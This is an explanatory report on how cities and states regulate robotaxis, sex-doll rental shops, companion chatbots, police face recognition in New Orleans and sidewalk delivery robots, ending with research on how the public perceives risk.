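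Local conditions also raise safety questions. At a four-hour Boston council hearing in July 2025, the city's chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, said that even safe Waymos would be unwelcome if they drove "like a confused out-of-state tourist", according to the public broadcaster GBH. Waymo's Mathew Walsh replied that the company already drove in similar cities, but his colleague David Margines conceded that it had not yet vetted its technology for snow. That was a fair point against launching in Boston that winter, though testing can resolve it.

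Better testing does not resolve the labour objection, because more drivers lose income if robotaxis work well. Steve South of Teamsters Local 25 told a rally before the hearing that rideshare jobs were "under attack". In San Diego, Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, who led the opposition, asked what would happen to people who pay their bills by driving. Portland and Washington both considered fees, retraining and gradual limits on fleet size as remedies. Portland Councilor Mitch Green thought that fees meant to cover the harm to drivers would have to be large.

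Boston's ordinance combines the safety and labour cases. Its title mentions the safety of workers, emergency crews and residents, yet it would keep a human operator on board however well the cars performed. A rule aimed only at safety would set out what a company had to show before it could remove the operator. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but if a council presents it as safety, the company can respond with crash statistics.

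A city's arguments also depend on the forum. California's two agencies do not consider the effect on taxi drivers' incomes when they decide on a licence, so a protest to the DMV has to be about safety. Unions take the question of jobs to councils, legislatures and governors.

Jobs are also part of the case for robotaxis. Carl Richardson, who coordinates disability access at the Massachusetts State House, told the Boston hearing that he had turned down work because he had no way to get there. Councilor Sharon Durkan, who chaired the transport committee, mentioned late-shift workers who finish after public transport has stopped. A fleet limit would leave such people waiting longer.

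### Uniform rules and Congress

Robotaxi companies want one set of rules because a trip across Los Angeles County can pass through several cities in half an hour, and a car can't change its software or pick up a safety operator at each boundary. Washington's bill took six months and a ten-hour hearing and still failed. A company that had to repeat that process in every city would expand very slowly, and if its crash figures are right, the delay would lead to preventable injuries.

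The argument is strongest for how the car drives. Waymo uses largely the same system everywhere, so a weakness at a work zone near Burlingame could appear in Phoenix too. The company evidently thought so when it stopped freeway driving in all its markets. The argument is weaker for where cars wait and load and how many a district can hold, because delivery vans and taxis already deal with kerb rules that differ from city to city.

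Congress has considered a national rule for years without agreeing on one. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states and cities from regulating the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles. States and cities could still have regulated registration, insurance and traffic, unless they used that authority to restrict the vehicles unreasonably. The Senate never passed its own version. A House subcommittee considered a new draft in early 2026, but it does not appear to have become law.

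A statute like the 2017 bill would affect states more than cities, because most cities already have little authority over robotaxis. It would put California's freeway restriction in doubt, since the DMV based it on how the cars performed. Boston and Portland would have to argue that requiring a human on board is a traffic rule rather than a restriction on the vehicle.

Mullin's bill has a different purpose, but it could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Under existing federal law, once a national vehicle safety standard covers some aspect of performance, a state or city may keep its own standard on that aspect only if it is identical. If Congress set a weak standard for how robotaxis behave around fire engines, and the bill did not allow stricter state rules, California could no longer set a stricter standard for San Francisco.

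## Companion devices: where cities acted first and where states did

In September 2018, Houston learned that the Toronto company KinkySdollS planned to open a shop there where customers could rent a lifelike doll by the half hour. The city council banned such rentals within about two weeks. It had far more power over this business than San Francisco has over robotaxis, because a shop stays in one place and Texas lets cities license sexually oriented businesses. Companion chatbots reach people through their phones and need no premises, and states have written the rules for them.

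### The Houston shop

KinkySdollS had run a shop in Toronto since 2017, and its Houston shop would have been its first in the United States. Its silicone dolls sold for $2,000 to $10,000, and the most expensive could hold conversations, according to Courthouse News. Before buying, customers could take a doll to a private room for $80 for 30 minutes or $120 for an hour. The company called this "rent before you buy" (Lozano, 2018, *No sex with robots! Houston bans anthropomorphic prostitutes*).

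No state or federal law prohibited the shop, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Sex robot brothels are now banned in Houston*. Zorkin (2018) pointed out in *Why the Fight Over Sex Robot Brothels Won’t be About “Prostitution”* that the Texas prostitution offence did not apply because it concerns sex with persons, not dolls. The first obstacle was the building code. The city halted work after inspectors found contractors putting in showers and wiring without a permit, KHOU reported. That could only delay the opening, since the company could still apply for the permits.

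Elijah Rising, a Christian group that campaigns against sex trafficking, collected more than 13,000 signatures on a petition against the shop. On 2 October, five people spoke against the shop at a council meeting and nobody spoke for it, according to the Houston City Council (2018) minutes. David Gamboa of Elijah Rising argued that the dolls would let men rehearse buying sex, and cited a medical journal article that had found no evidence that sex robots improve health or reduce trafficking. The company's owner, Yuval Gavriel, told a local station that the dolls would give men an alternative to buying "somebody's body", according to ABC7 News' *Houston council set to vote on sex robot brothel ban* (2018).

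Neither side had much evidence. Tamler Sommers, a philosophy professor at the University of Houston, said no empirical studies proved a link with trafficking (Houston Public Media, *Robot-Brothel Debate Has Houstonians Questioning The Morality, Future Of Sex With Devices*). He thought the real worry was what it would mean for Houston to have the country's first such business. Council members' remarks support this reading. Brenda Stardig did not want the city to be known worldwide for sex robots, and Greg Travis said Houston was "not Sin City". Travis also threatened to film everyone who went in and post the videos online.

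The council passed the amendment unanimously on 3 October. Mayor Sylvester Turner said it updated a 1990s ordinance and targeted no single business, though nobody had proposed updating the ordinance before KinkySdollS announced its plans.

### What the definition covers

Houston has no zoning, so the council used its permit rules for adult arcades, where customers pay to watch sexual material in booths. The ordinance had defined an arcade device as a coin-operated, electronic or mechanical machine that dispenses entertainment to five or fewer viewers for payment. The amendment added any "anthropomorphic device or object that is utilized for entertainment with one or more persons". It also made it an offence for an arcade's owner, operator or staff to knowingly allow a sexual act there, with or without a device.

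The old definition covered only machines, so it left out dolls with no electronics. The new definition includes them by adding the word "object". It also covers talking robots, because of their human shape. The first American ordinance that people describe as a ban on sex robots therefore doesn't depend on artificial intelligence, and it would have stopped the same shop even if none of the dolls talked.

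It is less clear whether the rule covers a chatbot on a screen. The added sentence doesn't define "anthropomorphic", and Lozano took it to mean a device that resembles a human, which a phone does not. But a screen in a paid booth would probably count under the old definition, as an electronic machine showing entertainment to a few viewers. Houston could then punish an operator who let customers have sex in the booth, but it could do nothing about the same chatbot on a customer's phone. Allaudin Abdulla, who spoke at the hearing, had warned that virtual reality might come next and asked for a rule that would not need changing within a year.

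The rule does not cover robots used at home, whatever their capabilities, because the offence applies only inside an adult arcade or mini-theatre. The company could still sell its dolls in Houston. Travis said it was weird but fine for people to order them for their own bedrooms.

Read literally, the definition also includes a ventriloquist's dummy, but that does little harm because the new offence concerns only sexual acts. The word "knowingly" is a bigger weakness. Jed Silverman, a Houston attorney who specialises in these businesses, said an operator could let customers spend time with a device in a back room and deny knowing what they did there.

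Harris County, which surrounds Houston, followed on 23 October. A county attorney said the county's wording matched the city's, according to Community Impact's *Harris County approves new regulations for sexually oriented businesses prohibiting robot brothels* (2018). The county's own summary (Harris County, 2018) suggests some differences. It describes a device "designed for" sexual activities, without mentioning a dummy, and bars any person from using one in a sexually oriented business, which seems to include customers. The penalty is a fine of up to $4,000 and up to a year in jail.

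Other cities did less. Toronto already had licensing and zoning rules for adult entertainment when KinkySdollS opened there, and the shop was still running when Houston voted. A second doll company lost a site in north Toronto in 2018 after its landlord turned it away. In Paris, Communist councillors asked the city to close a similar business, XDolls, that year. It stayed open because French law on brothels, like the Texas prostitution offence, covers people and not dolls.

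### A shop has an address

As of early December 2026, no American city appears to have passed an ordinance on companion chatbots. No county appears to have done so either, and no local government appears to have a rule on AI toys, but these two claims are less certain.

New York City's AI laws mostly govern its own agencies. New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025) describes an office to audit the tools that city departments use and investigate complaints about them. A 2026 bill comes closer to regulating chatbot companies. It would let elected officials and candidates forbid the owners of AI systems to generate fake images or recordings of them, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 504* (2026), but it would not address chatbots that act as romantic partners for teenagers.

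The main reason is probably that a city's usual tools apply to particular places. Houston's adult arcade permit covers a single building, costs $2,573.19 and requires a yearly inspection, according to the Houston Permitting Center's *Adult Arcade Permit*. The city also keeps sexually oriented businesses at least 1,500 feet from schools, churches, parks and homes. An inspector can visit the building, and the city can refuse to renew the permit. Portland, Oregon, also regulated physical places when it banned face recognition in shops and hotels.

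Suppose Houston instead banned chatbots that flirt with children. The company might be in California, its servers in a third state and the child on a bus that leaves the city mid-conversation. The lack of premises in Houston is not a complete legal barrier, because the council could base the rule on the user's location, as New York State has done. But the company would need to know which side of the city boundary each user was on, and might have to do the same for hundreds of other cities. If it applied Houston's rule everywhere to avoid this, one council would be governing conversations across the country. The company would more likely go to court, where Houston would also have to contend with a 2023 Texas law that bars cities from regulating fields already covered by several state codes, including the Business and Commerce Code.

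Toys that contain chatbots are an intermediate case. A council with the necessary authority could forbid local shops to sell them, but parents could still order the same toys online.

### State laws on companion chatbots

States can require a company to change its product for everyone within their borders, and their attorneys general can afford to sue large companies. New York acted first, passing a law as part of its annual budget. The law applies to AI companions, which it defines as systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering users, asking them unprompted questions about their feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters.

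| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Main requirement | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law article 47 | 5 November 2025 | All users | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and remind users they are not talking to a person | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for children | Disclosure, a self-harm protocol and annual reports | Injured users |
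| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Children under 18 | No "unsafe" companion features, and age checks | Attorney general |

Under article 47, operators must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. They must also interrupt long sessions with a reminder at least every three hours, but neither rule requires them to make the chatbot less affectionate.

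California's SB 243 added safety and reporting duties to the disclosure rules that earlier state laws relied on, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. It requires companies to stop their chatbots from showing children sexually explicit images. A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025 but promised to work on another bill the next year, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

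California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills in September 2026. Chatbot developers must now assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The package also limits chatbot sessions, according to CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

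New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 during a re-election campaign, goes further because it regulates the chatbot's personality. The text of S9051B, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve unsafe features. Four concern dangerous content or conduct, such as promoting suicide, encouraging secrecy or producing sexual material. Seven concern the things that make a chatbot feel like a friend. With children, it may not:

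- suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings;
- use health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago;
- deceive children about its mechanical nature.

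The twelfth item lets the attorney general add more features by regulation.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation in ordinary language, so it includes general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. Customer service bots and research tools are exempt if they can't talk about anything else.

The law defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. To keep companies from avoiding the rules by not asking users' ages, it also forbids the unsafe features unless the operator has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. A company that checks nobody's age therefore has to treat every user in New York as a child. Until the state's detailed regulations are in force, an operator may accept a user's word only if the user claims to be under 18. It has to offer at least two ways to check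 age, one of which must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. LaCasse noted in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies had little time to comply, with about two months between the signing and the start date.

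Jim Steyer, head of the watchdog group Common Sense Media, called it the strongest children's AI safety law in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, thought several of the categories broad or undefined, according to Levy. For example, a homework chatbot that tells a struggling pupil an essay is excellent might be flattering the pupil, and one that introduces itself as the pupil's tutor may be implying a professional relationship. The chatbot can probably lawfully remember that the pupil had trouble with fractions last week, but it cannot lawfully remember that the pupil was anxious about them. The rule on memory is clear enough for an engineer to implement, whereas the meaning of the rule on flattery depends on how the attorney general and the courts interpret it.

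Unlike California's SB 53 on catastrophic risk, the law has no clause overriding local rules. New York City could try to add its own rules, although a company would argue that the state had left no room for them.

In November Hochul also signed a five-year ban on selling AI-enabled children's toys (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). It covers talking dolls, stuffed animals and robots that use the internet to converse with children (TechSpot, *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots*, 2026). In 2026 California's Senate passed a moratorium on companion chatbots in toys. Other states have been slower. A chatbot bill failed in Alabama that year, and Arizona's governor vetoed one that both houses had passed (Public Citizen, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*).

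### What cities and counties can still do

A city can sue under existing laws. On 24 March 2026 Baltimore sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok. The case is about images, not companionship, so it gives little indication of whether a court would treat an overly affectionate chatbot as a consumer protection problem. It does show that a city can sue an AI company with no premises there. States have an advantage here too because they can pool their resources. Eight sued OpenAI together in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

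School districts control their own devices and networks, so they could block companion apps on them. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT, a general assistant, in January 2023 and dropped the block that May. Pupils could still use a blocked app on their own phones over a mobile connection, so unless the school also bans phones, a block mainly keeps the district from supplying the chatbot itself.

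Local agencies also help distribute companion devices. In 2022 New York State's Office for the Aging began giving older people who live alone a tabletop robot called ElliQ, and county offices helped choose who received one. A participating county can ask what the robot records and who sees the data, much as Somerville's council asks about police equipment, and can decline to recommend a product if the answers are poor.

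ElliQ starts conversations and remembers what its owner has told it about their health and family. The state therefore gives older residents a robot with some of the features that it will forbid for children. S9051B lets adults use these features, but only after an age check. On a plain reading, ElliQ's maker will have to establish from January that even the robot's elderly users are at least 18, and it can't rely on their word unless new regulations allow it.

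## What happened after the rules were passed

New Orleans banned face recognition and later allowed it again with conditions. It has one of the fullest public records of what police did under such rules. In May 2025 a newspaper revealed that officers had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, outside the system those conditions set up.

### The New Orleans ban and its repeal

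New Orleans officials had denied for years that city police used face recognition. In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that the police did use it, apparently without their superintendent's knowledge, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). The ACLU of Louisiana also obtained nearly 50 pages of emails, going back to 2018, in which officers asked the state police to run searches on photographs and video stills. One email explained how to fill in the standard request form, so the searches were routine even though they ran on the state's system.

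In December the council banned face recognition, predictive policing software and two other technologies. The law was weaker than the version that Eye on Surveillance, a local coalition, had proposed, but council members said they would add restrictions later.

New Orleans later loosened its ban on face recognition. Violent crime had risen sharply there, as in most large American cities, and the police force had shrunk to its smallest size in decades. The NOLA Coalition, a group of more than a hundred businesses and civic organisations, made repeal one of its first demands. Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a council member, was by then district attorney and told the council that face recognition "could be an amazing tool".

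In July 2022 the New Orleans City Council voted 4 to 2 to lift the bans. Mayor LaToya Cantrell called the vote "a tremendous stride towards greater public safety" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022). In August, three members who had opposed the repeal won unanimous support for a second ordinance, which required the police to report their searches to the council.

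The crime wave explains the political support for the repeal, but it is weak evidence that the ban did harm, because violence also rose in cities without one.

### What police reported to the council

New Orleans' 2022 rules allowed face recognition only for violent crimes and missing persons, and never for general tracking of people in public. According to *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, from the security professionals' association ASIS, a detective first had to exhaust other ways of identifying the suspect and then get a supervisor's approval. The department then sent a photograph to a state intelligence centre in Baton Rouge, which returned a name only if at least two staff members independently agreed on the match. A draft of the city's police policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, added that a match alone could not justify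 an arrest.

AH Datalytics, a consultant to the council, counted 15 requests by officers for face recognition searches between 1 October 2022 and 1 July 2023. Officers cancelled one after identifying the suspect by other means, and the department refused another because it concerned identity fraud. The 13 completed searches produced five possible names. Two were bad matches, and in a third case the police arrested a different man after finding that the person named had not been near the homicide. The other two cases were still open, and nobody identified by the software had been arrested.

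All 15 requests concerned Black people, 14 of them men. The dispute over whether the software makes more mistakes with Black faces therefore applied to every search the police requested.

The lawyers who monitored the department for a federal court, under a reform agreement known as a consent decree, also audited its searches in December 2023 and found 19 requests for that year (Office of the Consent Decree Monitor, 2024). The audit found that investigators and supervisors had made good-faith efforts to follow the policy, with a few minor faults. Only one request had produced a match that helped. Several investigators said they were reluctant to request another search because the process was slow and rarely gave them a name. The two periods overlap, so the 15 and the 19 can't be added together.

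Eye on Surveillance took the nine-month figures as proof that the technology does not work. Delay may explain why there were so few requests, but not why eight of the 13 completed searches produced no name. Poor images from street cameras or suspects missing from the database might explain that. The published figures show that the authorised system helped very little, but they don't separate these causes, so it is unclear how much of the fault lay with the software.

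### The alerts that nobody reported

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the non-profit Project NOLA in 2009. Its network has about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other buildings, and around 200 of them can recognise faces. Project NOLA has no contract with the city.

The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) described how the live system worked. Lagarde kept a watch list built partly from police mugshots. When a camera matched a passer-by to someone on the list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The officers looked the person up, went to the location and tried to make an arrest. Police could not search the system directly or change the list.

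The Post found that since early 2023 the network had played a part in dozens of arrests. At least four were of people charged only with nonviolent crimes, for which the 2022 rules did not allow a search. None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council. Officers did not mention face recognition in their own reports on most of the arrests for which the police supplied detailed records, so defendants might never learn of a match they could challenge.

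One case shows how far practice had moved from the official procedure. A detective investigating a snatched phone sent Lagarde stills of the suspect. Lagarde used a clothing-recognition tool to find earlier footage that showed his face more clearly, then used face recognition to suggest a name. The detective compared the suspect with photographs on social media and got a warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watch list, and a few days later an alert from the cameras placed him in the French Quarter. He was charged with robbery and pleaded guilty to theft. The police report said Lagarde had helped to identify him but left out the face recognition and the alert.

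The court's monitor had found good-faith compliance in December 2023, when the Project NOLA alerts had been running for most of the year. The monitor was probably right about the 19 requests that officers had filed and the auditors had reviewed. But the alerts required no request, so the audit could not have found that larger programme unless somebody had told the auditors to look for it.

Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests on its Facebook page, while police records showed only one arrest from the official system over roughly the same period. The two figures are not comparable, so the gap is not strong evidence for live alerts. Lagarde chose which cases to publicise, and Sergeant David Barnes, who oversees legal research for the police, said Lagarde sometimes overstated the technology's role. In Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy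 backlash*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that no public logs show how often the system was wrong or what happened to the people it misidentified.

### Was it a violation?

Williams, the district attorney, argued that the police had broken no rule. He said that Lagarde calling an officer about a crime is no different from a neighbour calling about something seen through a window. The rules partly support this argument, because they allowed police to use face recognition evidence that somebody volunteered.

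The argument works for a single phone call, but it is much weaker for officers who installed an app to receive alerts, or for the detective who sent Lagarde photographs of a phone thief. Accounts of the ordinance differ on what police could ask for. ASIS says they could request such evidence from an outside party for a specific crime, while the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*, which is sympathetic to Project NOLA, says they could not solicit alerts from outside providers. On either account, a standing feed of alerts about everyone on a private list looks much more like the general surveillance the council had ruled out than like a tip.

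Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, pointed out that Lagarde is not a government employee or contractor and so does not have to hand over information about matches that could be important in court. The council's reporting rule bound only the police, so it didn't cover the records of the organisation that ran the searches.

### The pause

Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA in April 2025 to turn off the automated alerts until it was clear they were lawful. A captain had raised the problem during a review. The Post had begun requesting records in February, so it is unclear whether the department would have acted without a reporter's questions. Project NOLA's own staff still received the alerts, and Lagarde said they passed locations to police by phone, text and email.

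Supporters soon had a good example when ten inmates escaped from the city's jail in May. The Metropolitan Crime Commission says that Project NOLA spotted two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the public alert and that police quickly caught both. Kirkpatrick credited face recognition with identifying one. The episode shows that live matching can find a known fugitive quickly, but not how often the cameras pick out the wrong person in routine use.

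New Orleans council members Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green proposed an ordinance that would have legalised live face recognition alerts. Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program* reported that the ordinance would have let either the police or an outside operator scan public places, but would have banned the use of the data for immigration enforcement. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, the reporting duties would have been awkward because they might have covered millions of scans each quarter, as the cameras scan every passing face.

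The ACLU asked the New Orleans council for a moratorium and an investigation. According to the Office of the Independent Police Monitor's *Monthly Community Report* (2025), the city's civilian oversight body then met officers and Lagarde and arranged a public forum for August. The council postponed the ordinance several times, and Thomas withdrew it in August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Thomas's spokesperson cited a new state law on immigration enforcement and the need for further study.

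Kirkpatrick wanted New Orleans to run its own live face recognition system, with limits such as a ban on identifying people at protests. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said that plan had stalled because federal or state agencies might take control of the system, and that the city had "defaulted to a private model".

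### Did the programme continue?

In April 2026 the national ACLU reported that the programme was still running. Stanley (2026), *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, relied on thousands of pages that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber had obtained through records requests. Emails in those records show officers sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that Project NOLA could locate suspects. One officer wanted footage from before a robbery that showed a man wearing a particular bag. Stanley acknowledged having no proof of use after November, but inferred that it had continued because there was no sign that officers had stopped.

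The answer depends on which part of the programme is meant:

- **Automatic alerts to officers' phones** seem to have stayed off. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that they remained disabled after Kirkpatrick met Lagarde on 4 November 2025.
- **Photographs sent by officers** continued at least until that month, on the evidence of the emails.
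- **Tips from Project NOLA** also continued. Lagarde said in December 2025 that the organisation kept track of whom the police were looking for and sent them "unsolicited" information. It also ran searches for state and federal agencies.

Stanley quotes an email of 5 November in which Lagarde told a detective that her account had been reactivated. The email probably refers to ordinary camera viewing, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears. Project NOLA had cut off officers' remote viewing in September because the city had given crime footage to a television company, and it restored access after the 4 November meeting.

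Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers who had sent photographs. The department dismissed them, reasoning that a request to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. Under that interpretation, police can have someone else run any search for them without reporting it. San Francisco's ordinance avoids this by also forbidding departments to obtain or use information from the technology.

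The pause seems to have reduced police use of the network. Project NOLA said requests for footage had fallen by nearly 80 per cent since May 2025, after supervisors allegedly warned officers they could face discipline, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. Wollenweber found no record of an order to stop, but the warnings may have been spoken. The 80 per cent figure is Project NOLA's own and covers ordinary footage as well as face recognition.

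Outside scrutiny of the New Orleans police has since weakened. The consent decree ended in November 2025, and the council wrote many of its requirements into local law, according to the Office of the Independent Police Monitor's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). That office remains, but it depends on the police for much of its data and can't fully verify it. In August 2026 the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). Reporting may work better for drones, because the department flies them itself. A month later the city turned down money from a $300 million federal programme for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* (2026).

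### Searches by neighbouring police forces

Police in Austin and San Francisco, which have full bans on police use of face recognition, have also covertly asked officers in neighbouring towns to run photographs for them, according to a 2024 Washington Post investigation. The investigation counted at least 13 such searches for Austin police after the city's 2020 ban. San Francisco's department acknowledged five requests since 2019 and said none had produced a match.

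A request of this kind is very hard for a council to detect because the software belongs to another agency, the city gets no invoice, and the officer who sent the photograph has good reason not to mention it.

Officers broke the bans in these cases, but the handful of searches found over several years may still be far fewer than police would have made with their own software. The known requests are a minimum, because the investigation could count only those that left a record or that police admitted. A ban most likely reduces searches but makes the remaining ones secret, so nobody checks the match or tells the defendant about it.

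### Face recognition and violent crime

The main statistical study of whether police use of face recognition reduces violence is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), which Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues published in the journal *Cities*. They used data on 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. Cities whose police adopted face recognition later had lower rates of homicide and other felony violence than the comparison predicted, and the difference was largest for the earliest adopters. The researchers found no sign that adoption increased racial disparities in arrests for violent crime. However, a 2022 study by some of the same researchers linked police use of face recognition to wider racial disparities in arrests overall, so the evidence on disparities is unsettled.

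The method is called difference-in-differences. If homicide falls by 10 per cent in cities that adopt the tool and by 4 per cent over the same years in cities that don't, the estimated effect is the difference, a fall of 6 percentage points. The calculation removes fixed differences between cities, such as geography, and changes that affect every city in the same year, such as a national recession.

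The estimate can't account for everything else that changes in a city around the time it adopts face recognition. A department that buys the software may also be buying cameras, hiring analysts or reorganising its detectives, and the estimate will then include some of the effect of those changes. Richer cities can afford more of all these things. If councils adopt the tool when violence is unusually high, some of the later fall would have happened anyway.

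New Orleans illustrates the problem, although its repeal came after the study's data end. The council restored face recognition during a crime wave, and by 2025 violent crime was at a historic low. A simple comparison would credit the tool, even though violence had fallen in much of the country. The 13 searches in nine months were too few to change the city's violent crime rate, even if every one had led to an arrest. Project NOLA's alerts may have done more, but a dataset built from official records would not include them.

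The study also does not test the effect of bans. The researchers compared cities that had face recognition with cities that did not, and most of the cities without it had never banned it. Testing a ban would require comparing cities that gave up the technology with similar cities that kept it. The data cover less than two years after the first municipal ban, in May 2019, and that period includes the first year of the pandemic. The result is still relevant to a council because it suggests that forgoing the technology may lead to more violence, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a city whose detectives hardly used it.

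### What the robot pilots found

Evaluations of sidewalk robots have mostly relied on watching them. When Pittsburgh ran a pilot, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University observed the robots on public sidewalks and interviewed people who met them. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), by David Weinberg and colleagues, reports that the robots distracted and obstructed pedestrians, including children and people with dogs. Some robots got stuck, and passers-by helped them. People who knew little about the robots invented explanations of what the machines were for. The researchers also heard about ways the robots could cause problems for disabled people.

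The study is direct evidence that robots sometimes block pavements, which companies and councils had mostly argued about from anecdotes. Because it covered one pilot, it can't show how often this happens or how a fleet of hundreds would behave. Some of the distraction might fade within a year as people get used to the robots, but a blocked kerb ramp would still be a barrier to wheelchair users.

The Pittsburgh pilot was one of four that the Knight Foundation, an American charity, supported with robots from the company Kiwibot. The others were in Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County. Urbanism Next, a research centre at the University of Oregon, documented all four. The pilots were mainly meant to help officials and residents learn about the machines before companies arrived in large numbers. They had small fleets and no comparison streets, and were not designed to measure injuries or test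 whether robot deliveries replaced car trips.

Chicago has a larger fleet and more complaints, but its records have a different weakness, which is possible bias. The companies have a reason to keep their injury reports narrow, and the petition against the robots collected incident reports from people who were already annoyed. Neither record gives an incident rate, because that also requires the number of trips. If Chicago's 100 or so robots each made ten trips a day, they would make 365,000 in a year, and 365 incidents would be one per thousand trips. Only the companies can do this calculation with real figures unless the city obtains them. Los Angeles is better placed to obtain such figures because it makes data sharing a condition of its permits.

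Even a reliable rate per trip would leave out what disability advocates care about most, because an average over all pedestrians can be low while the few wheelchair users on a robot's regular route are blocked every week. A useful record would also include who was blocked, where, and for how long.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | Can establish | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
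| Case history, such as New Orleans | That police got round a rule, and how | How common this is in other cities |
| Audit | Whether officers followed the rule in the cases on file | What they did without creating a file |
| Pilot | Which problems occur on real pavements | How often they would occur with a larger fleet |
| Statistical comparison | Whether outcomes differed, on average, between places with and without a tool | What else changed at the same time, and what a ban would do |

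A proper test of a face recognition ban would compare cities that passed one with similar cities that did not. It would count the searches made for each city's officers before and after the ban, including those that other agencies and private groups ran. The state centre in Baton Rouge and the police departments that helped Austin have some of this data. A council can't compel most of these agencies to release it, but a state legislature could require every agency that runs a search to record which department asked for it.

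## What surveys and public hearings show about perceived risk

Risk perception is people's judgment of how dangerous something is, which can differ from its measured harm. Support for regulating driverless cars doesn't closely follow the harm people expect from them. In May 2026, 71 per cent of American adults wanted the cars more regulated, but only 34 per cent thought widespread use would increase road deaths and injuries, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), so at least 37 per cent wanted stricter rules without expecting more casualties.

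### Why some risks frighten people more than others

The psychologist Paul Slovic set out the best-known explanation of perceived risk in *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987). It draws on psychometric studies, in which people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on scales such as how new the hazard is or how many people it could kill at once. Ratings on some scales rise and fall together, so a statistical technique called factor analysis can reduce them to two main dimensions.

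Slovic described two dimensions of perceived risk. Dread is high for hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many people at once, or that endanger people who get none of the benefit. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

Dread is the better predictor of what people want from government. The higher a hazard scores on it, the more people want strict regulation. Specialists tend to judge risk by expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. A plant with a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people has the same expected deaths as a road that kills ten people every year, but people would dread the plant far more. In one study that Slovic described, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest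 of 30 activities and technologies, while risk specialists ranked it 20th, below bicycles. Lay people could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but they meant something broader by "risk".

Perceived risk depends partly on control and consent. An analysis by the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards that others impose on them. Later studies found that control, familiarity and fairness also mattered.

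Delivery robots can seem trivial to one person and alarming to another. They are new, but they are slow and unlikely to kill anyone, so most people probably feel little dread. A wheelchair user who meets one on a narrow pavement may be alarmed because they haven't agreed to its presence, can't move it, and the delivery benefits someone else.

YouGov's figures suggest that control matters at least as much as consent to how safe people feel around driverless cars. Sixty-one per cent of respondents would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, and 62 per cent would as a pedestrian. With human drivers, the figures are 12 per cent for passengers and 26 per cent for pedestrians. Passengers choose to get into a car, while pedestrians have no say in which cars pass. The gap between the two groups may almost disappear with driverless cars because passengers have no driver to complain to.

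Slovic also argued that people treat accidents as signals of what may follow, so a minor failure in a new system can alarm them more than a train crash in a well-understood one. That would help explain why a video of a robotaxi stuck on trolley tracks can influence a council debate more than millions of miles driven without incident.

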